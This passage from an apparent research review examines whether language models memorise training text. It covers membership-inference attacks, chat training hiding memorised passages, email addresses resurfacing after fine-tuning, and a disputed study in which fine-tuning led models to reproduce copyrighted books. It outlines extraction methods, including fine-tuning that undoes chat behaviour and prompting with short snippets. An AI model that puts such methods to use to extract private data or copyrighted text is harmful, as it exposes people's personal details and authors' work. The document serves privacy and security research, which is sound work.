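Pretraining is closest to fine-tuning in number of passes when a developer repeats a source. Some sources get ten passes or more, compared with three epochs in most of the studies above, but the repeats are much further apart. In the GPT-2 experiment, each text was repeated about every 1.28 million tokens. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens with ten evenly spaced passes over a source, each text in that source would be repeated about every trillion tokens.

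Repeated passes also do not always make pretraining text easier to detect. Duan and colleagues tested attacks on a model called SILO as it made more passes over some of its sources. Attacks on posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, improved at first and then levelled off or became less effective. Attacks on mathematics problems became less effective with more passes. The model was also training on more data overall, which may have diluted the effect of the repeats.

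Data that comes last in pretraining is the other case close to fine-tuning, since the model has little time to forget it. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint random noise to the numerical form of some training texts and later tested the model for traces of it. The traces were clearer for texts seen late in the run. But the mid-training experiment by Banaei and colleagues showed that recency alone does not make a text easy to identify.

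Results from fine-tuned models are most likely to be a useful guide when a developer repeats a small source several times during mid-training, because the model sees the same text many times at short intervals and has little training afterwards. An outside attacker could also have a good reference model if the developer has published the version from before mid-training.

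## Whether fine-tuning brings out text memorised in pretraining

Fine-tuning can make a chat model reproduce text it memorised in pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data contains none of that text. The best evidence is that fine-tuned models have reproduced long passages of published books word for word. Researchers disagree about how much of a typical book the models reproduce, because the largest figures include matches as short as five words.

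The experiments below use fine-tuning to reveal text that models memorised in pretraining, whereas in the earlier ones models leaked the fine-tuning data itself. The output is evidence of such memorisation only if the text is missing from the fine-tuning data, is too long to match by chance and did not come from the prompt.

### Hidden and removed memorisation

Chat training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, may remove memorised text from the weights, or it may leave the text there but stop ordinary prompts from producing it. Either could explain why a chat product declines to continue a passage or paraphrases it.

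Hiding a passage can take very little change. Suppose that a pretrained model starts a 50-token passage with probability 0.5 and then gives each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 0.99. Its chance of producing the whole passage is

0.5 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.31

If chat training lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.0001, the chance of generating the whole passage falls to about one in 16,000. Users would almost never see the passage, but the model would still complete it 61% of the time once it had produced the first token.

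Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, compared the chat version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with a version that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. They prompted both with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and looked for exact copies of web text at least 50 tokens long. Such copies made up 0.02% of the chat version's output and at least 0.85% of the other version's. The researchers thought it more likely that chat training was hiding memorised text than that the chat version had memorised less.

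Fine-tuning the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 undid some of their chat behaviour. Both models then copied web text far more often than before, and almost none of the copied text was in the fine-tuning data. The models must have learned these long passages before fine-tuning, because a five-token prompt contains almost no information about the text that follows.

The results for Llama 2 are less clear. Its chat version produced no copies in the same test. After fine-tuning it produced some, but still fewer than the version without chat training. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model holds further memorised text that is harder to extract. Chat training may also have removed some memorised text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

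### Email addresses that resurface

A model may also start to output personal details some time after training on them. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two newer models on text containing email addresses that each appeared once (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025). They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 prompts. In up to a third of cases, the copy saved just after an address appeared did not output it, but a later copy did.

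Later text containing the same names was often the trigger. The researchers removed the later text that shared a name with 177 of these addresses, then repeated that stretch of training. The model still produced only 10 of them. Some of the others would probably have disappeared after any change to the data. In a test of just four addresses, the researchers replaced a whole stretch of training text with fresh text, and the model produced the addresses in only 36% of trials on average.

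Some of the addresses may also be guesses. A model that has just trained on several people called John could combine a common first name, a surname and a company's domain into an address that happens to be real. Researchers could measure how often this happens by counting the real addresses that a model produces without having trained on them.

In the experiment by Borkar and colleagues, the addresses that fine-tuning exposed came from earlier in the same fine-tuning run, and the researchers had checked that the original models did not reveal them. The experiment therefore did not test their conclusion that fine-tuning can expose personal information from pretraining. It is better evidence that an extraction test on one saved version of a model can miss details that a later version will reveal.

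Deleting data can also expose other details. The researchers removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The model produced new addresses, and only after four rounds of removal did it produce none. The first fine-tuned model had predicted the newly exposed addresses better than those that never came out, so the exposed ones had probably been close to extractable from the start.

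### Eighty-one books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) examined whether fine-tuning brings out memorised text from books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, they had fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they had fine-tuned them only on books by the novelist Haruki Murakami.

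The researchers divided each book into passages, gave the model a summary about half as long as each passage, and generated 100 versions. They then compared the output with the whole book:

coverage = words of the book inside at least one match of five or more words ÷ all words in the book

The coverage figures exclude stretches of five or more words that also appeared in the summary. Coverage reached 85% to 90% for some books, and the longest passage copied in a single output was over 460 words. Average coverage was 35.2% when the models had trained on the same author and 48.5% when they had trained on Murakami. The books tested with the Murakami-trained models included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, which probably explains the higher average. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never copied more than 26 consecutive words.

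A model fine-tuned on Murakami's writing cannot learn Margaret Atwood's sentences from it, so any long passage it reproduces from her or the other authors must have been learned in earlier training. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, so the effect is not specific to Murakami.

#### Three versions of one model

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after chat training, which allowed Liu and colleagues to test the same books at each stage:

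| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before chat training | Up to 92.0% |
| After chat training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After chat training and fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The longest stretch of a book that the first version covered was 2,680 words. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

This is the study's most direct evidence that chat training hides memorised text, because training on Murakami could not have restored text that chat training had removed. But the recovery was incomplete, so chat training may have removed some of the stored text, or a different kind of fine-tuning might have recovered more. The percentages are less reliable than the order of the three versions, because they depend on the disputed measure of coverage.

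### The dispute over five-word matches

Critics object that coverage counts matches too short to show memorisation. It accepts five matching words, while extraction studies usually require about 37. Five words can easily match by chance, especially with 100 attempts at every passage. Across 81 books and three models, the researchers generated roughly 24,300 books' worth of text.

High coverage can therefore occur without long verbatim matches. DeepSeek's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* was 38.9%, but none of its outputs contained more than 18 consecutive words from the target passage. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, with no match longer than 20 words.

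The summaries are another problem, because they contain names, events and some of the book's wording in its original order. Suppose a summary reads "Ruth, still angry about the letter, refuses to open the door to her uncle", and the book has "Ruth would not open the door". A capable model might write those six words from the summary without having seen the book. The longest run they share with the summary is "open the door", which is too short for the researchers' filter to remove, so all six words would count as memorised.

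One experiment suggests that such matches are common. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on simple synthetic stories and tested them on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's coverage of the novel rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after fine-tuning, although it copied no more than 18 consecutive words. A score of 19.4% for another book is therefore not evidence that the model memorised a fifth of it, since a model can reach that score with little sign of copying.

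The other two models had 20.3% and 28.2% coverage in this test. They also copied runs of up to 90 and 64 words, so part of their coverage was probably real memorisation. This suggests that fine-tuning on even unrelated synthetic text can bring out some of what a model has stored.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, by contrast, brought out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the synthetic stories. Style could also explain some of it, since a model fine-tuned on literary prose should match more short phrases in a novel than one fine-tuned on simple stories. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models' pretraining would help to separate the two explanations, because the models would not have seen that literary prose before.

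Liu and colleagues did not repeat the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models' training data ends, so they have no matched comparison.

### What the later version adds

The study first appeared in March 2026, and the criticism addresses a version that did not show how much of the coverage came from short matches and how much from long ones. The version of 9 September 2026 shows this and includes two estimates of chance overlap. Coverage averaged 0.9% when the researchers scored one book against another, unrelated book, and 11.1% when they scored a book against the output that fine-tuned models had produced for an unrelated book.

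Both averages are well below the main results, so chance overlap between unrelated texts cannot explain most of the coverage. But the models in the second test were given summaries of the wrong book, which would rarely contain the right names and events. With a summary of the right book, the share of false matches is probably higher than 11.1%, but nobody has measured it.

The same control also shows that GPT-4o's 7.4% coverage before fine-tuning is a poor baseline. Fine-tuned models writing about one book had more overlap with a different book than the original GPT-4o had with the book it was writing about. The averages cover different sets of books and models, but they suggest that fine-tuning increases short matches simply by making the output read more like a novel. The reported severalfold increase in coverage therefore overstates the increase in recall.

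Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that resembled their source passages more closely led to more copying. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. The test measured the longest matches, so this is good evidence that the summaries do not explain those. It is much weaker evidence about the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage.

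### Long matches

The breakdown by length assigns each covered word to the longest match that contains it. Multiplying these shares by average coverage gives a rough figure for the share of a typical test book:

| Length of match | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami | Approximate share of the book | Share of covered words, trained on the same author | Approximate share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
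| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% | 89.8% | 32% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Over three-quarters of the coverage in both groups thus comes from matches of under ten words. Counting only matches of at least 50 words lowers average coverage from 48.5% to about 3% for the models trained on Murakami, and from 35.2% to under 1% for those trained on the same author. These lower figures leave out shorter passages that the models did memorise, so they don't measure total memorisation either.

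The averages combine books with very different results. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o produced matches of at least 50 words that together covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Such matches covered 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* and the same share of *Twilight*. Neither chance nor a summary half as long as the passage can plausibly account for so much exact text, so GPT-4o must have stored large parts of these books before the researchers fine-tuned it.

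Among GPT-4o's matches with the book of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from somewhere other than the passage that the summary described. The summary is very unlikely to have supplied the wording of those matches, so they are particularly good evidence of recall.

The three models had high coverage of the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90, and largely reproduced the same words. Liu and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the companies trained on much of the same material. That is likely for famous books, but all three models also worked from the same summaries, which would produce some of the same short matches even if the models had not memorised the text.

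The long matches also suggest where the models learned the books. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, of 3.7 trillion and 4.5 trillion tokens, for the longest passages from each book. About 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, even ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two large pirated collections. These findings make it more likely that the models trained on complete copies than on scattered quotations alone, although the two web collections contain only part of the web.

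#### Recall and access to a book

Liu and colleagues' experiment does not support their suggestion that output like this could substitute for buying the books, because the summaries used as prompts came from the books themselves. Someone without the book could not write the same prompts, and would not know which fragments of the output were genuine or what order they belonged in. Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence of what a user could obtain, since they recovered books from production models without fine-tuning and needed only a short opening to do so.

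More text was recovered from popular books, as in the tests without fine-tuning. The correlation between coverage and a book's number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70. The recovery of *Coraline* therefore gives little reason to expect fine-tuning to bring out text that appeared only once in pretraining.
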